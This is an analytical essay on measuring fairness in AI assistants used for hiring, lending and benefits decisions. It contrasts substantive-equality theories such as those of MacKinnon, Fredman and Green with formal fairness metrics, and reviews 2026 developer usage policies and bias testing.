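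Critics have asked Fiss which groups his principle protects. When he applied it to measures against immigrants, a reply in Boston Review raised the question of why full members of a community shouldn't provide for one another before they provide for outsiders. Smith, in *Caste Recast*, agrees with Fiss that the Constitution forbids the creation of a near-caste, but argues that the case for this view must draw on history and politics as well as a list of consequences. An evaluator of a benefits system would have to decide whether the principle protects non-citizens before treating a high refusal rate among them as a sign of subordination.

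### Why a head count is not enough

MacKinnon regards disparate impact, which looks at results and ignores motive, as the closest that mainstream US law comes to substantive equality, but she still dismisses it as a "nose-counting exercise". In her view, a numerical imbalance may indicate discrimination, but people can measure one without understanding what they are counting.

MacKinnon's example is prostitution. Most people in prostitution are women and most pimps are men, so a head count shows one mostly female group and one mostly male group. A court could take this symmetry as evidence that the law doesn't discriminate. For MacKinnon, the important fact is that one group sells the other, which the head count leaves out.

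The same applies to a gap in selection rates. An assistant might shortlist graduates of one expensive private school ten percentage points less often than graduates of another, or shortlist Roma applicants ten points less often than everyone else. The gap is the same size in both cases, so the evaluator needs other information to know whether it falls along a social hierarchy.

MacKinnon adds that a single person can experience substantive inequality. If an assistant writes in one disabled applicant's file that customers may find her unpleasant to look at, there are no rates to compare, but the assistant has treated her as inferior because of the group she belongs to. MacKinnon also considers failing to act as serious as acting, whereas most metrics count only decisions that somebody made.

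These criticisms apply to every metric in use for hiring, lending and benefits, including those whose designers had substantive equality in mind. Counting still has some use. MacKinnon accepts that a large disparity "indicates something", and she cites many statistics herself. A number can be evidence that a practice supports a hierarchy, but someone has to show separately that the hierarchy exists and that the practice is part of it.

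### Metrics that a perfect predictor always passes

Some counts are better evidence than others. In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell call a fairness metric "bias preserving" if software that reproduces the outcomes in its data without error is guaranteed to pass it, and "bias transforming" if such software can fail it. Of 20 metrics from a 2018 review, they found that 13 were bias preserving, including separation and the main forms of sufficiency. Equal selection rates are bias transforming, because software that reproduces its data perfectly can approve two groups at very different rates.

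Most bias-preserving metrics compare errors, and an evaluator can define an error only by trusting some record of the right answer. In hiring, that record might list the people managers chose in the past. It might instead list those who passed probation, which looks more objective, but people can fail probation because their colleagues were hostile to them. Software that reproduces either list perfectly counts as making no errors, even though it also reproduces any bias in the list.

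Wachter and colleagues distinguish a system's technical faults from the social inequality it reflects. In 2020 the pandemic prevented school-leaving exams in England, so the regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to predict grades. The algorithm held down the grades of strong pupils at schools with weak past results, which disproportionately hurt poorer and ethnic minority pupils. After a public outcry, officials raised grades to match teachers' predictions. That fixed the technical fault, but not the unequal schooling that had produced the weak results.

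The label "bias preserving" suits some data better than others. If the record consists of past hiring decisions, the software may be copying a manager's prejudice, whereas if it consists of repaid loans, the software is predicting a real outcome that a lender has good reason to care about. Wachter and colleagues define "bias" neutrally, as any systematic preference for positive decisions about one group, but they use the word critically because they see the inequality created by past decisions as a problem. They accept that a reader who rejects this premise can also reject their objection to preserving bias.

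An evaluator who uses bias-transforming metrics has to state which differences between people she will accept as a reason for unequal results. Suppose that half of the logistics company's 400 CVs come from men and half from women, and that 20 of the men and 80 of the women have had a career break. The assistant longlists 30% of the applicants without a break and 10% of those with one.

| | Men | Women |
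|---|---|---|
| Applicants without a career break | 180 | 120 |
| Longlisted | 54 | 36 |
| Applicants with a career break | 20 | 80 |
| Longlisted | 2 | 8 |
| Share of all applicants longlisted | 28% | 22% |

Women's selection rate is about 79% of men's, so the assistant fails the four-fifths rule. The gap disappears if the evaluator compares only applicants with the same career pattern, and a paired test that changes only the names also finds no gap. The assistant treats similar applicants alike, since the two men and eight women on the longlist with career breaks faced the same odds.

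The result therefore depends on whether career breaks are an acceptable reason. That is partly an empirical question about whether breaks predict how well someone does the job. Under MacKinnon's test, it also matters whether penalizing career breaks is one of the ways a society keeps women's earnings below men's. Wachter and colleagues note that employers who reward consecutive years of work punish interruptions that women commonly experience, for example when they care for relatives.

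Wachter and colleagues warn that developers may pick whichever factors make their systems look good, and recommend publishing the choice with summary statistics so that others can dispute it. They also warn that blindly enforcing equal approval rates in lending could leave a disadvantaged group worse off. They consider both kinds of metric acceptable for diagnosis and advise using as many as possible. For making decisions, they recommend bias-transforming metrics specifically in fields with a history of unjust inequality, where the law aims at substantive equality.

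### Green's three steps

Green thinks that even a better metric would not address the main problem. His alternative, "substantive algorithmic fairness", starts with a concern about inequality in a particular decision.

In the first step, diagnosis, the evaluator asks whether the disparities in the data reflect a social hierarchy and whether the decision makes a hierarchy worse. If the answer to both questions is no, Green's flowchart leads to the ordinary formal methods. Suppose an assistant that reads scanned forms makes more mistakes with surnames late in the alphabet. People with those surnames aren't a subordinated group, so comparing error rates is enough. Green expects the answer to be yes in many high-stakes decisions.

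The second step is to look for reforms, which Green divides into two types. Relational reforms reduce the disparities that people bring to the decision, while structural reforms reduce the harm to those who are turned down. In US college admissions, for example, a relational reform would distribute school funding more fairly or broaden the definition of academic merit, and a structural reform would create more ways to live comfortably without a degree. Neither requires the college to choose between a uniform standard and special treatment, the choice that dominates public debate.

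The question of what an algorithm could contribute comes only in the third step, and the answer may be nothing. Green's main example is the decision to jail a defendant before trial. He argues that relying on even a perfectly accurate risk score would mean jailing a larger share of Black defendants, and so punishing them for conditions that discrimination created. Better housing and education could reduce the difference in risk, and courts could respond to high risk with support instead of detention. Algorithms could then help direct that support or clear old criminal records.

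Green refuses to turn his approach into a mathematical model because he thinks a formula would narrow and distort the idea. He offers questions without a checklist of required answers, and admits that people will dispute what counts as a hierarchy. He observes that supporters of formal methods tend to answer no to both diagnostic questions, even about pretrial detention. He would give disadvantaged communities a strong voice in the diagnosis because he believes they are generally better at recognising hierarchies. They may be, but the result would then depend on who takes part, so the approach gives little help to a developer who wants two teams to reach the same finding.

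### Hiring, lending and benefits

The following applications of the three steps are illustrations. Green doesn't work through these cases, and the facts are invented.

In the hiring example, the evaluator finds that women take more career breaks because they do more of the unpaid care, and that losing interviews lowers their later earnings. A relational reform would be paid leave that fathers use, or a job description that asks for skills instead of continuous experience. The company could also make the ranking matter less by offering a second route to interview, such as a short work trial. The assistant might then be more useful for finding evidence of skills in each of the 400 CVs than for ranking them. An evaluator would want to know how many people with career breaks reach an interview, as well as the interview rates for women and men.

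In lending, the evaluator traces B's lower repayment rate to low pay and a lack of savings. Refusing a loan can make these problems worse, because a plumber who can't buy a van earns less and looks like a worse risk next year. Higher wages would be a relational reform, but no lender can bring them about alone. A structural reform could change the terms of the loan. The lender in the earlier example earned $1,000 on a good loan and lost $3,000 on a bad one, so it required a 75% chance of repayment. If a public guarantee covered $2,000 of each loss, the lender would profit on average from loans with more than a 50% chance of repayment. More people from B would qualify, with the same threshold for everyone. But the guarantee protects the lender, so the scheme would also need to limit what borrowers owe after a default. Otherwise it would expose more of them to debts they can't pay. An assistant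 could identify applicants who qualify for the scheme and explain the terms.

In benefits decisions, the measured harm can depend heavily on whether an evaluator counts everyone who is eligible or only those who apply. Suppose that 1,000 families in each of two groups are eligible for food aid. In group A, 900 apply. In group B, whose members more often work irregular hours for several employers, only 600 manage to collect the paperwork and apply. With the agency's assistant, 95% of eligible applicants in each group receive aid, so the false negative rate is 5% in both. But 430 eligible families in B go without food aid, compared with 145 in A.

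If B is a subordinated group, the missing applications reflect its position in the labour market, and going without food aid deepens its poverty. The agency could get income records directly from employers, which would be a relational reform because irregular work would no longer mean more paperwork. It could also pay families provisionally while documents are outstanding, so that a missing payslip does less harm. An assistant could help find eligible families who haven't applied. Green cites a San Francisco project that used data to keep mothers and babies in a nutrition programme.

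### Whether a developer should measure differently

In all three illustrations, someone other than the company that trained the model would have to make most of the useful reforms. A developer can't raise wages or make a state pay families provisionally. One could conclude that MacKinnon and Green have made a case for reforming institutions but not for changing the developer's metrics. Green's refusal to formalise seems to support this. He also suspects that technology companies like formal fairness because they can embrace it without giving anything up, and a company could use a "hierarchy score" to advertise its products in much the same way.

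But the choice of metric affects whether anyone notices that an institution needs reform. A developer that publishes only error-rate comparisons will report less harm as its models become more accurate, whatever happens to the people affected. When the lender in the earlier example replaces its imperfect model with a perfect one, the differences in error rates stay at zero, but the gap in approvals grows from 14 points to 20. Someone who saw only the error rates would conclude that nothing had changed for group B.

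Developers also make some structural choices themselves, such as whether their terms allow an employer to reject people automatically, and whether an assistant that finds a document missing recommends refusal or drafts a request for it. To make those choices well, a developer needs to know who loses from each option and how much. Equal error rates don't measure this, since one applicant may lose a weekend to paperwork after a refusal while another loses a month of food.

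A harm metric can record what happens to people without assigning fault. Defenders of formal metrics may object that using the raw gap in selection rates means blaming the developer for wages it didn't set. That would be a good objection to a fine or an automatic ban on release, but it is much weaker against measurement. The developer can publish the raw gap next to the gap that remains after accounting for qualifications, and state which qualifications it accepted as reasons.

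The argument for substantive equality therefore supports adding measurements. Evaluators should report selection rates alongside error rates, and benefits agencies should count the eligible people who never applied. Evaluators should also track what happens after a decision, since people don't always use a system's advice as its designers expect. Green reports that risk scores did not increase pretrial releases as much as expected, largely because judges responded to them in punitive and racially biased ways.

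The argument doesn't support dropping the formal metrics. An assistant that wrongly refuses eligible claimants harms them whatever their group, and error rates are the most direct way to detect this. The argument also doesn't supply a number that a developer could use to determine when a system subordinates people. Some researchers have tried to build such measures, while others, including the legal scholar Sandra Fredman, reject the premise that substantive equality is only about hierarchy.

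## The case for a test with several dimensions

Suppose a blind woman who cleans offices for three employers claims income support worth $600 a month. She is eligible, but the agency's AI assistant can't reconcile her payslips, so it writes "possible fraud" in her file and recommends refusal. A caseworker agrees. The appeal form doesn't work with her screen reader, and nobody answers the agency's phone.

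An evaluator who compares error rates will count this as one false negative. Under MacKinnon's test, the evaluator would ask whether refusals like this one help keep disabled people ranked below others. Some lawyers and philosophers who share the aim of substantive equality think this question can't be the whole test. They would look separately at the lost money, the accusation, the unanswered phone and the unreadable form, since an agency could fix any one of these and leave the rest.

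### Fredman's four dimensions

Sandra Fredman, an Oxford law professor and barrister, first outlined her framework in a 2002 paper for Britain's Equal Opportunities Commission, according to the University of Oxford's *A fresh approach to assessing equality in human rights law*. *Substantive equality revisited* (Fredman, 2016) sets out a fuller version, in which the right to equality has four aims: to reduce the disadvantage that some groups suffer; to combat stigma, stereotypes, prejudice and violence; to give excluded people a voice and a part in social life; and to make room for difference by changing institutions.

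Disadvantage mainly means low pay, unemployment and poor access to resources such as credit. It also covers a lack of power or of real options. A household's income may look adequate even though the woman in it has no access to the money, and a mother may "choose" insecure part-time work because everyone assumes she will look after the children. Since the aim is to help disadvantaged people, making others worse off doesn't achieve it. Fredman contrasts this approach with the case of Jackson, Mississippi, which closed all its swimming pools after being ordered to desegregate them. The US Supreme Court found no breach of equality, because the city had treated Black and white residents identically.

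Stigma can harm people who have lost no money. If the agency paid the cleaner but kept the fraud note in her file, it would still have treated her as a suspect. Fredman prefers the term "recognition" to "dignity" here because a person's sense of who she is depends partly on how other people treat her.

Participation includes political voice and a place in community life. In *Andrews*, the case about the citizenship rule for lawyers, the Canadian court extended protection to non-citizens because their lack of political power let others easily overlook their interests. An evaluator of the benefits system would therefore ask whether claimants had any say in the rules the assistant applies, as well as whether this claimant can appeal.

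Accommodating difference means changing an institution so that people don't have to conform to it. The agency could make an exception and take the cleaner's appeal by phone, or it could redesign the form. Some critics dislike exceptions because they leave the "normal" arrangement in place. Fredman thinks the right choice depends on the case. For example, a building site can exempt Sikhs who wear turbans from its hard-hat rule without abolishing hard hats. She also rejects the complaint that accommodation costs too much, because failing to accommodate people already burdens someone. An inaccessible form may save the agency money, but it burdens the cleaner.

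### The dispute over a single principle

Fredman arrives at four aims partly by criticizing each principle that others have proposed as the only one. Equal results, for example, can hide inequality. A firm might promote as many women as men, and so have excellent selection rates, yet the women may have succeeded by working the hours that men with wives at home have always worked and by paying other women badly to look after their children.

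Courts have had trouble using dignity to decide equality claims. In the Canadian case *Gosselin*, welfare claimants under thirty received much less than older ones unless they joined a work or education programme. The programmes had far too few places, and many young people fell into poverty. The majority rejected the claim of age discrimination because the lower payments didn't show that the state valued young people's dignity less. The court later conceded, in *R. v. Kapp*, that dignity had become an extra burden on people claiming equality. Judges can also use dignity to support opposite results. When Nelson Mandela pardoned women prisoners with young children, a father who was the sole carer of his children challenged the pardon. One South African judge held that the pardon hadn't fundamentally impaired fathers' dignity, while a dissenting colleague thought that assuming women to be the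 main carers was an affront to dignity.

MacKinnon replied to Fredman in the same issue of the *International Journal of Constitutional Law*, arguing that a single principle, hierarchy, is the core of inequality, and Fredman followed with a rejoinder. MacKinnon treats low pay and contempt as signs of a ranking. Someone who records the signs without the ranking may be unable to explain why the four dimensions belong on one list. Nearly every wrongly refused claimant loses money, and many find it hard to appeal, so without some further condition the list would cover any badly run office.

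Fredman's article answers this difficulty by treating poverty by itself as a matter for other rights, such as the right to social security. Poverty becomes a matter of equality when it falls disproportionately on a group that also faces stigma, exclusion or structural barriers. In *Reimagining power relations* (Fredman, 2017), she adds that race, gender and disability are not simply stand-ins for poverty, because stigma can persist when someone is well off.

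This brings the two positions close together. A group that is poorer than others, despised, unheard and badly served is very likely to be one that MacKinnon would call subordinated. The positions could still lead to different results in cases like *Gosselin*. The claimants' poverty was severe, but it is hard to describe the young as a group with a lasting low rank, because everyone is under thirty for a time. Fredman argues that imposing such poverty can itself be a failure of recognition. A test based only on hierarchy might miss that failure.

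Fredman also discusses *Khosa*, which bears on whether a benefits system must count refusing non-citizens as a possible harm. South Africa had restricted child benefit and old-age pensions to citizens. The Constitutional Court struck down the restriction, noting that it both deprived permanent residents of support and marked them as inferior. The material loss and the stigma supported each other as evidence.

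### Other ways to divide the harm

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's theory of relational equality makes the contrast between one test and several less sharp. She cares whether people can relate to one another as equals, which doesn't require them to own the same amount. Like MacKinnon, she opposes social hierarchy, but she distinguishes three kinds, which emptywheel's *Freedom and Equality* (2019) lists as command, standing and esteem. Roughly, these concern who can give orders without answering for them, whose interests count when institutions make decisions, and who receives respect or contempt. An evaluator looking for "hierarchy" would therefore have three things to check.

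Anderson's remedies also go beyond transferring income. In *How Does Inequality Matter?* (Cato Unbound, 2009), she argues that governments can reduce economic inequality by breaking up the largest banks, promoting unions or ending zoning rules that keep poorer people out of an area. Unions, for example, change who controls labour, and so who has bargaining power.

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young divided oppression into five "faces". Exploitation means that one group's work mainly benefits another. Marginalization is exclusion from social and economic life, and powerlessness is having no authority over the rules one lives under. Cultural imperialism occurs when a dominant group makes its experience the norm and treats everyone else as deviant. Violence counts as oppression when society makes it possible and even acceptable to attack members of a group.

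In *Faces of Inequality*, the legal philosopher Sophia Moreau treats subordination, the loss of deliberative freedom and the denial of basic goods as three wrongs, any one of which is enough to make discrimination wrongful. Deliberative freedom is, roughly, the freedom to decide how to live without having to count a trait such as one's race, or other people's assumptions about it, as a drawback. Basic goods are those that a particular person needs in order to take part in her society as an equal, so an accessible appeal form could be a basic good for the cleaner even if nobody else needs it.

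The table shows one way to classify her losses under each account.

| Loss | Fredman | Anderson | Young | Moreau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $600 a month | Disadvantage | Loss of the means to live as an equal | Marginalization | Denial of a basic good |
| "Possible fraud" in her file | Stigma | Lower esteem | Cultural imperialism | Subordination |
| Nobody answers the phone | Lack of voice | Unaccountable command | Powerlessness | Subordination |
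| Form that she can't read | Failure to accommodate difference | Lower standing | Cultural imperialism | Denial of a basic good |

MacKinnon would not need separate columns for the four losses. If the refusal is part of how a society keeps disabled people down, all four are evidence of the cleaner's lower standing as a disabled person.

The accounts agree more than their different terms suggest, but an evaluator using Moreau's would also look for a harm that isn't in the table. The cleaner may turn down extra hours next year because a change in her wages could prompt another accusation. The evaluator would have to ask her about this, because the agency never made a decision about it and so no file would show it.

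A sceptic could object that none of this is needed, because the cleaner was legally entitled to the money and the agency wronged her whether or not she is blind. Moreau attributes a general form of this view to Peter Westen and Joseph Raz. She accepts that one can condemn the lack of safe drinking water on some Indigenous reserves in Canada by appealing to everyone's right to water. But neighbouring communities have clean water, which seems to give a further reason for complaint, and she thinks a theory of discrimination should try to explain it. The question is far from settled. In *Equality Subordination and Methodology in Discrimination Theory*, a reply to critics of her book, Moreau observes that they disagree with one another as deeply as they do with her.

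### Two applications to algorithms

Zhang's *Affirmative Algorithms* (2022) applies Anderson's theory to the scores that US courts use when deciding whether to jail defendants before trial. The theory holds that people need basic capabilities in each of three roles: food and shelter as human beings, education and a choice of occupation as participants in the economy, and political rights and freedom from stigma as citizens. Zhang finds that detention damages these capabilities more in some places than in others.

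Zhang distinguishes two ways equally accurate scores can produce unequal harm. Errors can be concentrated on one group, as false positives were in the COMPAS dispute. Equalising the error rates solves that problem. But errors can also compound an existing injustice. Suppose that, among defendants who would not reoffend, 20% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants are jailed. In a neighbourhood where many adults are already in prison, each further detention adds to the strain on families and weakens the networks through which people find work. Zhang argues that this happens more often in majority-Black neighbourhoods, so equal error rates still leave Black communities with more of the harm.

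Zhang concludes that courts that use such scores should lower them slightly for Black defendants. This goes further than correcting for biased arrest data. Even if a court could predict the future perfectly, she would have it release some Black defendants who would go on to commit minor crimes.

One worry is that people released because of lower scores would commit crimes against other residents of the same neighbourhoods. Zhang replies that detention also harms public safety, citing research in which defendants held for at least three days were more likely to be rearrested later than those released sooner. She adds that only 1% of defendants released before trial in Washington, D.C. committed a violent offence. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it covers only people whom courts chose to release, and lower scores would free others whom the tool rates as riskier. Zhang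 explains which way to move the scores but leaves the amount, and the balance with public safety, to democratic decisions in each jurisdiction.

In a shorter example from the same paper, closer to benefits decisions, Los Angeles County uses an algorithm to decide which homeless people receive housing. There aren't enough homes for all of them. A lottery would give everyone the same chance and satisfy many fairness metrics, but just as many people would remain homeless. Zhang considers the shortage itself the failure of equality. An evaluator who agreed would report both the number of people still without housing and any comparison between groups.

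*The Digital Faces of Oppression and Domination* (Naudts, 2024) applies Young's ideas to data-driven systems in general. Young described two forms of injustice, oppression, which prevents people from developing and using their abilities, and domination, which prevents them from helping to decide the conditions they live under. Domination can exist even if nobody interferes. If an agency can change the assistant's rules without explaining itself to claimants, it dominates them even in years when it leaves the rules unchanged.

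Young's categories draw attention to people whom a comparison of applicants would leave out. Data workers in poorer countries label violent and sexual material, often with little psychological support, so that companies can sell better language models. Naudts counts this as exploitation. He also describes a smartphone app that let Boston residents report potholes. As few as 16% of older residents in lower-income groups had a smartphone, so the app collected the least data where people had the fewest resources. Collecting more data isn't always the answer, because poor and disabled people often have to give up their privacy to receive aid, and systems that could help them by including them in the data can also put them under surveillance.

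Naudts warns against calling every disadvantage oppression and, following Young, reserves the word for social groups with a shared position and history. Software also sorts people into categories that nobody recognises as a group, such as claimants who file late at night from an old phone. If an assistant treats them badly, he thinks this deserves attention but should be called something else. Like Fredman, he uses the longer list to observe harm but still needs facts about social groups to classify it.

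### Conflicts and weights

A test with several dimensions gives an evaluator more to observe. She can add up unpaid benefits, read the notes that an assistant writes in people's files, time the wait for an appeal and test the forms with a screen reader. She can do all this without first deciding how a whole society ranks disabled people, so evaluators who disagree about that could still agree on much of what they find.

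The disadvantage is that the dimensions can conflict. Fredman cites British research on free school meals, which relieve poverty but can mark out the children who receive them. About 20% of entitled children didn't take the meals, and a third of the pupils surveyed and over two-fifths of parents mentioned embarrassment or fear of teasing. Fredman declines to rank the four aims and would instead look for a solution that takes account of all of them. A school could often do this, for example by having every child pay with the same kind of card.

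A developer choosing between two finished models doesn't always have that option. Suppose that, among 1,000 eligible claimants, model X wrongly refuses 40 and wrongly describes 10 as possible frauds, while model Y wrongly refuses 25 and wrongly describes 60 as possible frauds. Y causes 15 fewer wrongful refusals but 50 more false accusations, so it is less harmful only if a wrongful refusal is more than about 3.3 times as harmful as a false accusation. The four dimensions don't specify how to weigh these harms against each other. South African law has a similar gap. Fredman points out that the constitution allows measures to help people disadvantaged by unfair discrimination but provides no metric for comparing different kinds or degrees of disadvantage.

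The list of dimensions is also a choice. UN Women's *The challenge for public policy* has only three headings (resources, respect and voice) and treats structural change as the result of progress on all three. Fredman acknowledges that the boundaries between her dimensions are fluid, so an evaluator who added up scores for each might count the cleaner's unreadable form twice, as a failure to accommodate her and as a cause of her lost income.

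A single test avoids double counting but still requires weights. An evaluator deciding whether X or Y does more to keep disabled people in a low position would have to compare refusals with accusations, and she would do it within one judgement, where others would find the comparison harder to check. Hierarchy does give her a reason to weight one loss more heavily than another. If suspicion of disabled claimants makes it politically easy to cut their benefits, 50 false accusations may do more lasting damage than 15 refusals that the agency later reverses.

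It therefore makes sense to record the losses separately and use evidence about hierarchy to interpret them. In the choice between X and Y, the developer would publish both counts and the weight it gave to each, so that a critic could try another weight and see whether the answer changed. It could also ask claimants how they compare a month without support with a false accusation of fraud, which would give them some of the voice that Fredman calls for.

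## The case for leaving outcomes to deployers

The developer in that example knew how many eligible claimants each model would wrongly refuse. A real developer seldom does, because the agency holds the files and decides what to do with the assistant's advice. Developers therefore test how a model behaves in general, set terms of use, and expect the employer, lender or agency to answer for what happens to applicants. This arrangement spares developers a good deal of cost and blame, but there is also a serious argument for it.

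### What the deployer knows

Suppose two companies ask an assistant to rank applicants and to put fluent Polish speakers first. One runs a helpline for Polish customers. The other runs a warehouse where nobody needs Polish, and its manager wants to hire other Poles. The developer's model receives the same instruction from both, so only someone who knows the jobs can tell that the first company has a good reason and the second is excluding people by national origin. In *Griggs*, the diploma case, the Court also asked whether a hiring requirement was related to the job.

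The deployer also determines how much a score matters. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the assistant's top 20 contains 13 men and 7 women, while its top 100 contains 54 men and 46 women. An employer that interviews the top 20 has a selection-rate ratio of 0.54 and fails the four-fifths rule, while one that interviews the top 100 has a ratio of 0.85 and passes. The developer therefore has no single ratio to publish, even though the scores are the same in both cases.

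Deployers control most of the remedies as well. An employer can drop a job requirement or interview more people, and an agency can accept a late payslip. Most of Green's reforms are of this kind, so someone who shares his view of equality could still want deployers to be mainly responsible.

Leaving outcomes to deployers also makes it clearer whom a rejected applicant can complain to. She usually knows which company turned her down, and that company can reverse the decision. If the employer and the developer were jointly responsible, each could blame the other. A developer that tried to control outcomes would need data on the race, religion and health of its customers' applicants, and would have to choose which groups to compare in each country.

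The case for leaving outcomes to deployers is weaker the more judgement they hand over to the assistant. Defenders sometimes argue that nobody holds a spreadsheet company responsible for the rankings its customers produce. That comparison works when the deployer supplies the criteria, as an employer does by writing the spreadsheet's formula. But an assistant asked for "the best twenty" applicants has to supply its own criteria, which come from the developer's training.

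### The terms of use in late 2026

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on November 12 and applies to both direct customers and businesses that use Claude through a cloud provider. Anthropic's announcement, *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), describes most of the changes as clarifications.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* names eleven high-risk areas, including credit, employment and public benefits. Employment covers screening, ranking, advancing and rejecting candidates, as well as promotion, pay, shifts, performance reviews and dismissal. Public benefits covers decisions on eligibility and amounts, including suspension and termination. Credit includes assessing creditworthiness as well as approving or refusing the loan. A recruiter who asks Claude to rank 400 CVs is therefore using it for a high-risk recommendation, even if she makes every hiring decision herself.

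She must then have a qualified person "meaningfully review" the recommendation before anyone acts on it. The reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendation, the training or experience to evaluate it, and a licence where the law requires one. The company must also tell applicants clearly that it used AI, though it needn't name Claude.

A year earlier, the recruiter might have been exempt from both duties. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) stated that the high-risk requirements applied to "consumer-facing" outputs and not to dealings between businesses. An employer could have argued that a ranking seen only by its own recruiters didn't reach a consumer. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks companies' terms, still recorded the phrase "specific consumer-facing use cases" in spring 2026. The current policy omits that phrase and applies the requirements to anyone who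 uses Anthropic's products to make a high-risk recommendation.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, reports Anthropic's position that the duties have not changed. That may be so, but the plain wording now applies them to more deployers. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, notes that the eleven areas replace seven broader categories, and that Anthropic can now act when it suspects a violation, whereas the old text required it to learn of one.

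OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on November 20 and are much shorter on this subject. They bar customers from automating "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". Those areas include employment, credit and essential government services. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) already told users not to make automated decisions about jobs or credit without human involvement. OpenAI's general *Usage policies* in force in late 2025 referred to high-stakes "decisions". The change to "actions" adds other steps that materially affect a person, such as transactions and submissions.

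| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Effective date | November 12, 2026 | November 20, 2026 |
| Hiring, credit and benefits covered | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer | Trained or experienced person who can change the recommendation | A human, with no stated qualifications |
| Duty to tell the person affected | Yes | None stated |
| Duty to count outcomes by group | None | None |

Public agencies may get different terms. If Anthropic judges the safeguards adequate, it can write contracts that tailor its restrictions to a government customer's mission. OpenAI can grant approved partners exceptions case by case.

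### What deployers don't have to count

Neither company asks a deployer to compare how groups fare. Anthropic's policy comes close when it says that a customer that connects Claude to machinery should assess the potential impact on "individuals, groups or populations", but it has no equivalent for a customer that uses Claude to rank job applicants or assess benefit claims.

Anthropic prohibits discriminatory practices and lists race, caste and disability among the protected attributes. OpenAI's 2025 guidelines for ChatGPT agent also named discrimination. OpenAI's current general policy doesn't use the word, although it forbids interfering with people's human rights and reminds customers that they must still obey the law. These bans work reasonably well against a manager who asks for a pretext to reject women. They do less about ordinary use, because a deployer that never compares outcomes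 across groups has no reason to think it is breaking them.

A deployer that wants to count outcomes by group needs to know which group each applicant belongs to. OpenAI forbids customers to classify people by inferring sensitive attributes. This protects applicants from profiling, but it probably also stops a deployer from having the assistant guess ethnicity from surnames. The deployer would have to ask applicants, and some won't answer.

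Many deployers are also too small to learn much from their own figures. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a company, and an unbiased process picks 20 of the 200 for interview. Women's selection rate will fall below four-fifths of the men's by chance about one time in four. If results from 50 such companies are combined, the probability falls to about one in 10,000. Pooled data could therefore reveal a modest bias in a widely used model that no single deployer could detect. This weakens the argument from knowledge, because a deployer that knows the job may still be unable to tell a faulty model from chance.

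The high-risk requirements in Anthropic's policy also don't apply to internal summaries or analysis that stop short of the final recommendation. Anthropic has a good reason for some such exclusion, since a duty to review and disclose every summary would cover much of an office's work. But when the assistant summarised the plumber's loan file and left out the reason for her missed payment, it may have decided the case in practice, because a loan officer who reads only the summary can't notice what is missing. The lender could still treat that summary as exempt.

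Another exception works in claimants' favour. Where the law permits, an agency can let the assistant grant or continue a benefit without human review but require a person to check refusals and partial approvals. This focuses human review on the decisions where a mistake hurts the claimant most. It can also create a disparity that approval rates don't show. Suppose the assistant grants 80% of claims from group A and 60% of claims from group B on the day they arrive, and the rest wait six weeks for a caseworker, who approves them all. Both groups have a 100% approval rate, but the average wait is 8.4 days in group A and 16.8 days in group B. An agency that uses the exception should therefore measure waiting times too.

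### What developers test

If deployers are responsible for outcomes, they need to know what kind of model they have bought. Developers have run relevant studies, including one by Anthropic that examined decisions fairly similar to those in hiring, lending and benefits.

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, used a language model to write 70 scenarios in which someone must say yes or no to a person, such as a loan applicant. They filled each scenario with short profiles that differed only in age, race and gender, and recorded the probability of a yes from Claude 2.0. They then compared the results with those for a 60-year-old white man, on a log-odds scale. If the probability of a yes is 75% for him and 80% for an otherwise identical woman, the odds are 3 and 4, and the difference is ln 4 − ln 3, or about 0.29 in her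 favour.

Without corrective instructions, Claude 2.0 tended to favour women and non-white people and to disfavour people over 60. Adding a statement to the prompt, such as a reminder that discrimination is illegal, reduced the differences considerably. This supports leaving outcomes to deployers, because they write the prompts. But a deployer who writes a careless prompt may get a more discriminatory assistant from the same model.

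The study was a large paired test, with the strengths and limits of that method. Claude read a paragraph about each invented person, which is much shorter than a real loan file, and judged each person separately instead of ranking hundreds. The model tested is also now several generations old.

In OpenAI's best-known fairness study, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) tested fairness to the user by comparing ChatGPT's answers to users whose names suggested different genders or ethnicities. They found no difference in overall quality, and fewer than 1% of the differences that did appear reflected harmful stereotypes. These findings are useful for assessing a chatbot that helps someone write a CV, but of little use for an assistant that ranks CVs, because its user is the recruiter and the person at risk is the applicant.

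Developers now report most of their safety tests in system cards, the documents they publish with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 1, 2026) has three tests under the heading of bias and integrity: political even-handedness, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ).

BBQ consists of multiple-choice questions about short scenes. One might describe a grandmother and her granddaughter at a cash machine, followed by a question about which of them couldn't work it. If the text doesn't contain the answer, the correct choice is that it can't be determined, and a model that picks the grandmother has relied on a stereotype. Other versions include the answer, to test whether the model accepts evidence that contradicts the stereotype. A model that does badly on BBQ is a poor choice for reading CVs, but passing shows only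 that it avoids unsupported answers to questions of this form. BBQ doesn't test how a model compares competing applicants or treats career breaks, so a model could answer every question correctly and still penalise gaps in employment.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 followed three weeks later. Its summary describes performance on the standard safety evaluations, including bias and integrity, as broadly comparable to that of Claude Opus 5. The specific changes it reports in this area are slightly more even-handed answers to political prompts and a change in the election-integrity score that is within the margin of error. Neither result helps an employer predict who will get an interview, though an employer could reasonably want to know both.

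OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has chapters on model safety, robustness, health, hallucinations, alignment and monitorability, but no heading in them refers to bias or fairness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, covers many of the same topics. Tests for bias may appear under other headings, but a lender looking for results on discrimination would have trouble finding any.

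### Requests to discriminate

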